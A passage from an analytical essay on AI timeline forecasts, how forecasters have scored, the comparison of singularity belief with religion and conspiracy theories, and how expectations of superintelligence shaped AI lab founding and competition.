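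In a test that others could check, Armstrong and Sotala measured the gap between the date a person predicted for human-level AI and the estimated date of that person's death. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. He and Sotala could estimate the predictor's date of death in 55 cases.

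Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About nine would fall there by chance if the gaps were spread evenly over thirty years on either side. AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in a later version of the data. If the law held, older people would predict a much shorter wait, because they have fewer years left, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

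Some well-known forecasters fit the law better than others. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Adams died in 1918, more than a century before his deadline. Kelly's own small search found some support for a weaker version of the law, that many people expect the event within their lifetime. But fear of death isn't needed to explain this, because almost anyone under sixty who says "in twenty years" expects to be alive then.

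Armstrong and Sotala's result makes it unlikely that fear of death explains the dates people give for human-level AI. It does not rule out stronger wishful thinking in predictions of uploading or a singularity. As AI Impacts notes, either of those might save people from dying, whereas human-level AI would not by itself.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away. A prediction in that range makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't soon be proved wrong. The 33 predictions they classed as non-expert showed much the same pattern, and so did 15 older predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

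Part of that conclusion was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Good, Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The error does not affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which did not use that column.

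Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them and found that the groups differed after all. Researchers working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Of their predictions, 54 per cent fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

### Who answers the surveys

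Among predictions in the same collection made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The AGI researchers may have known more about their subject. But people who think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it, and people often underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* concludes that each of these explanations would produce a similar distribution of dates and roughly fit the data.

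It therefore matters who answers a survey. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be an even chance that a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of that point. The table gives the median answers.

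| Group | Invited | Answered | Even chance of human-level AI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 60% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 50% |
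| All | about 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 75% |

The AGI group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42 per cent of those who answered, and its date of 2040 is the same as the overall one. The other three groups gave dates eight to ten years later, a modest difference for a question about several decades. The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The AGI group gave superintelligence a 90 per cent chance, while the most cited authors gave it 50 per cent. Even the AGI group gave only a 15 per cent chance of it happening within two years, so the poll gives little support to the fastest version of claim 4.

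Nonresponse is a further problem. Müller and Bostrom told the people they invited that the answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have put sceptics off. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, replied: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not responded and pressed them by email. Three answered, and the dates they predicted were not clearly later than those of their groups. But these three may have little in common with the people who still refused.

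An earlier audience gave very different answers. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41 per cent of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a higher standard than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, so the change of audience can explain only part of the difference.

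### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics have also made checkable forecasts. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, agrees with Kurzweil that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks technology as a whole will level off too. He used the same method to forecast that internet use would level off near 72 per cent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

His general point holds even though his forecast was wrong, since internet use cannot exceed 100 per cent and had to level off somewhere. But knowing that a curve will bend is much easier than knowing where. The equation for an S-curve with ceiling *L* and midpoint *t*<sub>0</sub> is *L*/(1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t*−*t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>). Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential *L*e<sup>*k*(*t*−*t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>. Doubling the ceiling then has the same effect on the early data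 as moving the midpoint earlier, so nobody can tell from that data whether the ceiling is low or high. This is as much a problem for sceptics who say AI is about to level off as for believers who say it won't.

In a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. They were more sceptical about AI than the experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the tournament, gives their median date for "advanced AI" as 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts.

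In 2025 the organisers scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
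| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This is a bad result for people who expected slow progress, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions. But the same improvements in language models probably raised the scores on all four, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

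Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that these methods suited many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably better than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

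Experts have not always underestimated AI. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* later scored the answers and found them roughly right. But the Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, and its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as experts did in the tournament.

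### The current spread of dates

Recent median forecasts range from 2028 to 2116, partly because they are forecasts of different things.

| Who made the forecast | When | What they were dating | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online forecasters | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Online forecasters | July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters on an expert panel | Spring 2026 | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
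| Experts on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| Authors of AI papers | October 2023 | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Authors of AI papers | October 2023 | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The online forecasters use Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. Its "weakly general" system has to pass a handful of mostly written tests, while the stronger version must also manage physical work, such as assembling a model car. The stricter definition accounts for a difference of about four years between the site's two forecasts. Metaculus analyzed its own record on AI questions and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It also disputed a critic's claim that its yes-or-no forecasts had done little better than chance.

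The figures for 2047 and 2050 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance. The panel's standard for AGI is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's typical human, because a tenth of professionals would still outperform a system that just missed it. Superforecasters on this panel expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters changed their minds, but they are no longer more sceptical than the experts.

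The widest gap between predictions is within one survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, asking some when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the median answers were 69 years apart. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not when employers would adopt them. Many of the researchers probably had no settled date in mind, and the wording of the question shaped the one they gave.

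Readers can also misunderstand what a forecast was about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panel would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. It originally reported the answers as the probability of each kind of progress, then corrected the report after readers pointed out the error.

The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, try to date a narrower milestone that is closer to claim 2. They call it the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the summer of 2026 they said their timelines had become slightly shorter. Someone could accept both their forecast for the coder and the 2050 median for AGI if they expected AI to take a long time to get from writing software to doing every other kind of office work.

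### What a good record can tell us

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions, which included recent AI progress, with their estimates of long-run risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, writing with the institute, had already warned that there was little evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to technical subjects or long periods.

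Nobody could check the long-run forecasts for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants on those questions for predicting what the other participants would say. People who did this well tended to give lower estimates of the risk from AI. But the superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group whose members often discuss forecasts together. Their higher scores may show that they knew their colleagues well, rather than that they could predict the future.

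The recent surprises are mostly evidence for claim 1. People who expected machines to do badly at mathematics and exams for years were wrong, and should take short timelines for human-level AI more seriously. The surprises are much weaker evidence for claim 3, the acceleration, because a forecaster could have missed the results by underestimating steady progress. The tournament's scored questions also closed by mid-2025, before Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace.

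Even a correct forecast of human-level AI would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) splits the question into three steps: human-level AI arrives within a century, it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent than people, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. He thinks a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps a probability between 10 and 90 per cent, and the third between 20 and 90, assuming in each case that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives a probability for all three of between 0.2 and about 73 per cent. If human-level AI arrived tomorrow, the range would still be 2 to 81 per cent.

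The forecasts scored so far bear even less on claim 5, that people become obsolete. An AI can win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad without putting mathematicians out of work. The tournament does include a question about the share of people in rich countries who will be working or looking for work in 2030. The answer would be some evidence about whether machines are replacing people, though not about whether people's lives still matter. In a pilot on claim 3, METR (2025) and the institute asked only eight experts and ten superforecasters how much acceleration and social change they would expect if AI systems reached particular levels of ability. Their answers can be checked as AI reaches those levels.

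## What the comparison with religion shows and does not show

Critics compared the singularity with religion long before anyone could score the forecasts or measure the growth rates, and by 2026 the comparison was very common. *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) argued that technology leaders' "eschatology", or beliefs about the future, is shaping the AI that companies develop behind closed doors. *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026) republished a book review in which Farrell calls Yudkowsky an AI "guru".

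People who expect AI to change the world also use the comparison with religion against one another. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. According to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop quickly, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", meaning people who warn that AI could kill everyone.

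People who compare the singularity to religion may mean that the idea resembles older religious beliefs, that it descends from them, or that people believe in it without evidence. These are separate claims, because a forecast could resemble an old prophecy without descending from it, or descend from one and still be supported by good evidence.

### Resemblance

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gives the most detailed account of the resemblance. He calls the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "Apocalyptic AI". *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four features that these ideas share with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. The table pairs each feature with its older counterpart, as *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes it.

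| Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief | Apocalyptic AI |
|---|---|
| Good and evil are in conflict | The mind is valuable, and the body holds it back |
| Good people suffer under the forces of evil | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades |
| God will soon establish a kingdom free of evil | Technology will soon produce a virtual world of superintelligent machines |
| People will receive glorified bodies and live there forever | People will upload their minds into machines and live forever as software |

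Like the ancient writers, Moravec and Kurzweil also expect the dead to be "resurrected", in their case by future minds that simulate them in enough detail. They treat the whole sequence as inevitable, as those writers treated God's plan.

These parallels are close, and Kurzweil himself has called his work a "spiritual quest". But most of the parallels concern uploading, immortality and resurrection, which are not part of claims 1 to 4. Good's intelligence explosion requires only machines that can design better machines. Even the writers Geraci groups together disagree about uploading. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains rather than leave their bodies behind. The resemblance to religion is therefore much stronger for what Kurzweil hopes will happen to people than for the idea that AI progress will accelerate.

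A movement could also be religious in Geraci's sense and still make accurate predictions, because his definition of religion does not mention evidence. He takes it from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups, which want technology to take people beyond their biological limits, fit this definition easily. Geraci does not claim that this makes their predictions wrong. He wants the public to debate the religious promises in popular books about robots, which he thinks are important "whether or not they are plausible".

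Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* argues that policymakers can worry less about warnings of an AI apocalypse because the predictions are so similar to earlier ones and mainly reveal very old fears. This does not follow, because a forecast can resemble an apocalypse story and still be correct. A nuclear war would also resemble one, with fire from the sky and whole cities destroyed, and governments were right to make policy about it. Believers can make the same argument about AI. People have imagined so many ends of the world that almost any real catastrophe would resemble one of them.

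The singularity's resemblance to religion is some evidence against it if it places the singularity among predictions with a poor record. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a religious community founded in Bedford, England, in 1919. Its members waited for the return of Christ until the last of them died in 2012. If predictions of an imminent transformation of the world almost always fail, a new one should start with a low probability.

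It is hard to decide which past predictions to compare the singularity with. Prophecies of the end of the world have a terrible record, but forecasts that engineers would build a particular machine, such as an aeroplane or a moon rocket, have a mixed one. Some believers joke that if the singularity is a religion, it is the only one with a plausible mechanism. Whichever comparison we choose, the record affects only the starting probability, which should then change with the evidence about AI.

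The anthropologist Beth Singler found religious reasoning in a community that saw itself as opposed to religion. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* is about a thought experiment posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In it, a future superintelligence punishes anyone who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The post caused so much anxiety that the forum deleted it. Singler traces how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments. Her title alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they could lose so much by not believing if he exists. She treats the expectation of such a superintelligence as "implicit religion", a term for secular commitments that function like a religion.

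The episode is good evidence that people can reject religion and still reason in religious patterns. It bears mainly on claim 6, that the singularity demands devotion. The basilisk is a poor argument for that claim, because someone could just as easily imagine a superintelligence that punishes people for helping. But rejecting the basilisk is no reason to change one's mind about whether AI will accelerate AI research.

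In 2012 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot made a similar comparison about the hope of living forever as software, and she also examined whether the hope makes sense. People who hold it usually think that a person is a pattern of information that survives as long as a computer runs it. If a computer made two copies of someone's mind, the copies would be two individuals, so they could not both be the original person. But a single copy would be made in exactly the same way, so there is no more reason to think it is the original than to think either of the two is.

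This objection would be just as strong if no religion had ever promised an afterlife. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen agreed with Proudfoot about the religious parallels, but replied that only philosophers care about such fine distinctions. He seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, since anyone thinking of uploading would want to know whether they would survive it. Proudfoot herself noted that a psychological explanation of why people believe in the singularity would not show that the belief is false.

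### Descent

Geraci argues that belief in uploading and transcendent machines is a result of apocalyptic religion, not merely similar to it. He offers Japan as a contrast. Followers of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, see spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rocks. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has also claimed that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci concludes that religious background influences how people receive technology.

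The contrast supports this conclusion only modestly, because Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Geraci himself says the subject needs considerably more data. The contrast is also about attitudes, and a Japanese engineer and an American one could attach very different meanings to a robot and still agree about how fast computers are improving.

The best-known argument about descent is more political and comes from the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they believe drive the race to build AGI.

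| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology can take people beyond the limits of body, mind and lifespan |
| Extropianism | A 1990s community that discussed AI, mind uploading and life on other planets |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity would be good, and people should help to bring it about |
| Cosmism | People will merge with technology and fulfil most of the promises of religion |
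| Rationalism | The LessWrong community's project of improving how people reason |
| Effective altruism | A similar approach to ethics and charity |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority |

Torres and Gebru trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, and Torres and Gebru find eugenic attitudes in the later movements too. Torres also connects the bundle to today's AI companies. RNS reports that Altman has said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders and some of its early funders had ties to effective altruism.

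The links between people and companies are fairly easy to check. Most objections are to treating the movements as one. The philosopher Seth Lazar told RNS that the thesis is "highly polemical" and ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal.

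Torres replies that these are family disputes, which can be vicious even though the family shares almost everything else. Brennan concedes part of the point, remarking that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. But Torres's reply makes the thesis hard to test. If both agreement and bitter disagreement count as evidence of a shared faith, nothing the members say could count against the thesis. Torres even includes effective accelerationism in the family, though it formed partly to mock effective altruism.

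The order of events limits what the thesis can explain. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, when transhumanism was the only one of the seven movements with a name. The other six inherited the idea, so their history cannot explain where it came from, but it may explain who spread it and what those people hoped for. That is more relevant to claims 5 and 6.

### When a belief's origin counts against it

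Even if Torres and Gebru were right about every historical link, that would not show that the singularity won't happen. Judging a claim's truth by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the biblical creation. Later observations supported what we now call the Big Bang.

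Torres's opponents could commit the same fallacy. Torres grew up in an evangelical church, has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now predicts that any attempt to realise the techno-utopian vision will end in human extinction. Dismissing this prediction as another apocalyptic prophecy from a disappointed believer would not show that it is wrong.

A belief's origin does count against it, however, when the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is unreliable for the same reason, even though it is sometimes right.

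Bayes's rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives claim 3 a 30 per cent chance of being true and then learns that an expert believes it.

| Chance the expert would believe it if true | Chance the expert would believe it if false | The reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |

In the first row, the expert mostly follows the evidence, so the opinion is worth a lot. In the last row, the expert is so hopeful that they would hold the same opinion whether or not it was true, so it is worth nothing. Even then, the reader's probability does not fall below 30 per cent, just as a stuck thermometer is not evidence that the room is cold. A critic needs evidence about AI itself to lower the probability below that.

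The critic also has to show that the cause would produce the belief whether or not the belief is true, which is harder than finding parallels with Revelation. Armstrong and Sotala looked for one such cause, fear of death, and found little sign that it determines the dates people predict. Hope could easily have inflated the Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity, but it has much less effect on a model's benchmark scores.

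### Lack of evidence

A belief's resemblance to religion and its religious origins do not show whether good evidence supports it. In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello addressed that question directly, arguing that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning that it rests on faith rather than on proof or observation.

Their argument starts from events that are "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed", meaning events that would matter enormously, that nobody has observed, and that lie well in the past or the future. Their main examples are the miracles of Christianity, but they say the singularity also qualifies, whether or not it is religious in nature.

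A belief can be reasonable even if it concerns something weighty, unseen and far in the future. Astronomers, for example, have good reasons to expect that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Whether such a belief is reasonable depends on the argument for it. A rationalist argument deduces the predicted event from premises that are certain, while an empiricist argument supports it with observations. Bringsjord and his co-authors concluded that the case for the singularity is neither kind of argument.

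They tested Chalmers's argument, whose first premise is that there will be human-level AI. To show that this is not certain, they described a way it could be false. Suppose that human minds can compute things that no ordinary computer can, that AI runs on ordinary computers, and that the process of building AI is an ordinary computation. Then AI can never reach the human level. They also held that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so if this one is uncertain, the conclusion is too.

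Two believers replied in the same volume. Michael Anissimov thought the scenario very unlikely. Cognitive scientists generally treat intelligence as a collection of algorithms, and according to the Church–Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can run any algorithm. This makes the first premise more plausible but not certain, so it does not refute the paper's point. A better answer is that the premises do not need to be certain, because Chalmers gave only a probability for human-level AI this century.

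Anissimov also suspected that many sceptics start from a feeling that people have something no machine could duplicate, and look for arguments afterwards. He noted that earlier beliefs in human uniqueness, such as the idea that people are separate from the animal kingdom, had turned out to be wrong. Like the record of failed apocalypses, this history is a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether the sceptics' belief is wrong.

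Vinge conceded more, agreeing that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics and that people can rarely run decisive experiments on future technology. He recommended considering several scenarios and watching for signs of each. He also answered the complaint that believers never explain how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. If a machine could pass the Turing test, he argued, running it much faster would give what he called "weak superhumanity". He was content for some of the people involved to be "somewhat fideistic", because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but also invent less. Even if that is a good reason to have such entrepreneurs, it is not evidence that their predictions are true.

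Evidence since 2012 has weakened the charge of fideism. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" proposed as a milestone a computer that could write a program when given a simple function in standard mathematical notation. Vinge thought the software of 2012 could probably do this, and today's coding agents do far more. Researchers have also measured AI's contribution to AI research, and METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. People who accept claims 1 and 2 can therefore defend them with evidence. The evidence for claim 3 is incomplete because nobody has shown that *r* is above 1, and nobody has observed the superintelligence in claim 4.

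The charge still applies to people who are more confident than this evidence allows. A person who gives claim 4 a 20 per cent chance can defend that figure by pointing to the measurements and their limits. Anyone who is certain that the claim is true, or certain that it is false, must be relying on something else. Bringsjord and his co-authors said that their verdict would hold whatever happened later. They are right about anyone who believed without evidence in 2012, because later events can't turn a guess into a justified belief, but the same person may have good evidence now.

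Kevin Kelly, who proposed the Maes–Garreau law, also based his comparison with religion on a lack of evidence. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) identified five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and argued that if they have no basis in evidence, the expectation is "more akin to a religious belief".

| Assumption | Kelly's objection |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, and only the resources going into AI grow exponentially |
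| AI will become a general-purpose intelligence | No mind is general-purpose, because every design involves trade-offs |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Only something like brain tissue could think like a person at a practical speed |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No other physical quantity is infinite, and the limit may be close to us |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Experiments take time, however fast anyone thinks |

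His objection to general-purpose AI has held up least well. He expected hundreds of specialised kinds of mind, but the same language models now write essays, computer code and mathematical proofs. Two of his other objections dispute assumptions that believers do not need. AI could do AI research without thinking like a person, and claim 4 requires intelligence far above ours, not infinite intelligence.

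His point about experiments is still strong and anticipates the later debate over whether limited computing power will slow automated research. The objection about exponential growth is harder to judge. Kurzweil had told him that each new level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation and complexity. The Epoch index rises in much the same way, but as Walsh observed, the shape of the curve depends on how intelligence is measured.

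Kelly's title refers to Pacific islanders who saw aircraft bring goods during the Second World War and, as he tells it, formed cults that prayed for more. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the aircraft and the cargo were real and the islanders were wrong about what would bring them back. The comparison holds only if the work of AI companies does as little to improve AI's abilities as prayer did to bring back the aircraft, which is hard to argue now. Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the probability of a singularity was greater than zero.

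### The comparison with conspiracy theories

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, MIT Technology Review, October 2025) makes a different comparison, with conspiracy thinking. Heaven calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and writes that other parallels with conspiracy thinking begin to stand out once readers see this. But if readers notice those parallels only after accepting that AGI is a dream, the parallels cannot be evidence for that claim.

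A conspiracy theory usually says that a group is secretly behind events, whereas AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. The comparison works better for how some people protect their belief in AGI. A conspiracy theorist can treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up, and a believer in AGI can answer every missed date with a later date or a looser definition. It is fair to criticize anyone who does this, but a critic can do so by pointing to the old date and the new one, without mentioning conspiracy theories.

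Critics of the AI industry have faced the same accusation. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes called Torres and Gebru's TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory, and The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (2026) warns that reasonable fears about AI can turn into conspiracy theories. The label is as weak an argument against sceptics as it is against believers. Sennesh and Hughes also object that Torres and Gebru group together philosophies that contradict one another. This objection is more useful because readers can check it against what those philosophies say.

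A more plausible suspicion is about the interests of the people making the predictions. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) observes that the loudest "prophets" of superintelligence are the people building it, and argues that when the public accepts AGI as inevitable, it stops asking whether anyone should build it. Companies can benefit from this belief without any secret plot, even when their leaders sincerely hold it. If those leaders would predict superintelligence whether or not it was coming, their predictions are weak evidence that it is. But that is no reason to think it is not coming, or to discount forecasters who have nothing to gain from predicting it.

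## How the expectation directs money, research and competition

A prediction can change events even if it is poor evidence about them, because people act on it. In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail, because its depositors all withdraw their money at once. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of heavy traffic sends so many drivers elsewhere that the road stays clear.

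The expectation of a singularity may attract money and staff that bring powerful AI nearer, or it may alarm people enough that they slow down. Both happened in 2026, sometimes at the same company.

### From forecast to target

*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, a 2006 review by Borup, Brown, Konrad and Van Lente, argues that expectations help to create a technology as well as describe it, because they attract investment, make projects look legitimate and guide what researchers work on. Van Lente's earlier work describes how a promise can become a requirement. Researchers promise a result to win support. Once funders believe the promise, the researchers have to deliver, and competitors feel they must work on the same thing.

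The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. He later changed the doubling time to two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would require and when. Suppliers of lenses and chemicals could prepare for chips that nobody had designed yet, and chip makers that fell behind schedule could expect to lose customers to those that kept up. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

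Even with the schedule, research effort had to rise steeply to keep the doublings going. The schedule also worked only because smaller transistors were physically possible. If aircraft makers had agreed to double airliners' speed every two years, they would have missed the target almost at once.

Fisher and Severini describe how Vinge and Kurzweil both used Moore's law as a template for technology in general. But companies kept Moore's law going partly by agreeing to meet it, which makes it weaker evidence that technology follows a law regardless of what people decide.

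### Why rivals join in

Competition plays much the same role in AI as the roadmap did for chips. Vinge called the singularity inevitable in 1983 without mentioning rivalry. In his 1993 essay, he added the argument that if one country holds back, someone else will get there first. Fisher and Severini think this "competition explosion" should be added to Chalmers's intelligence explosion and speed explosion as a third mechanism. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

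A company may pay to join the race to human-level AI even if its board thinks the project will probably fail. Suppose being first would be worth $2 trillion to the company, and that joining costs $100 billion and gives it a one-in-four chance of winning if the technology works at all. The company can expect to gain from joining whenever it puts the chance of the technology working above 20 per cent (0.2 × ¼ × $2 trillion = $100 billion). If a persuasive forecast raises its estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, the $100 billion becomes worth spending, even though the company still thinks the technology will probably not work. The threshold is lower if a rival's success would destroy the company's existing business.

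### The founding of the laboratories

The founders of the leading AI companies took the idea of superintelligence seriously before most investors did. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021) describes how Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky and Kurzweil had helped set up, to reach the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel became one of their first backers, and Google bought the company in 2014.

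The purchase helped to produce a competitor. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This is nearly the same argument Vinge made, and Altman used it as a reason to start OpenAI, which he and Musk launched that December.

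Some of the writers who influenced these founders meant to warn them. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with being critical in the decision to start OpenAI, yet RNS reports that Yudkowsky argues everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is largely about how such a machine could threaten humanity, and according to Fisher and Severini, Altman, Musk, Thiel and Bill Gates endorsed it. Some readers concluded from these warnings that the technology would be extremely powerful, and acted on that conclusion.

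Philanthropists who accepted the warning paid for research on AI safety. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for this purpose in January 2015. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, pledged $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, hoping to influence how it handled risk. The money therefore supported both safety research and an organization trying to build AGI.

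Several OpenAI researchers later decided that the company was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the strategy in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by making safety something that others have to match. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. But he concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a leader draws its rivals into competing on both safety and speed, which is not worth it if the safety standards at the top are still inadequate.

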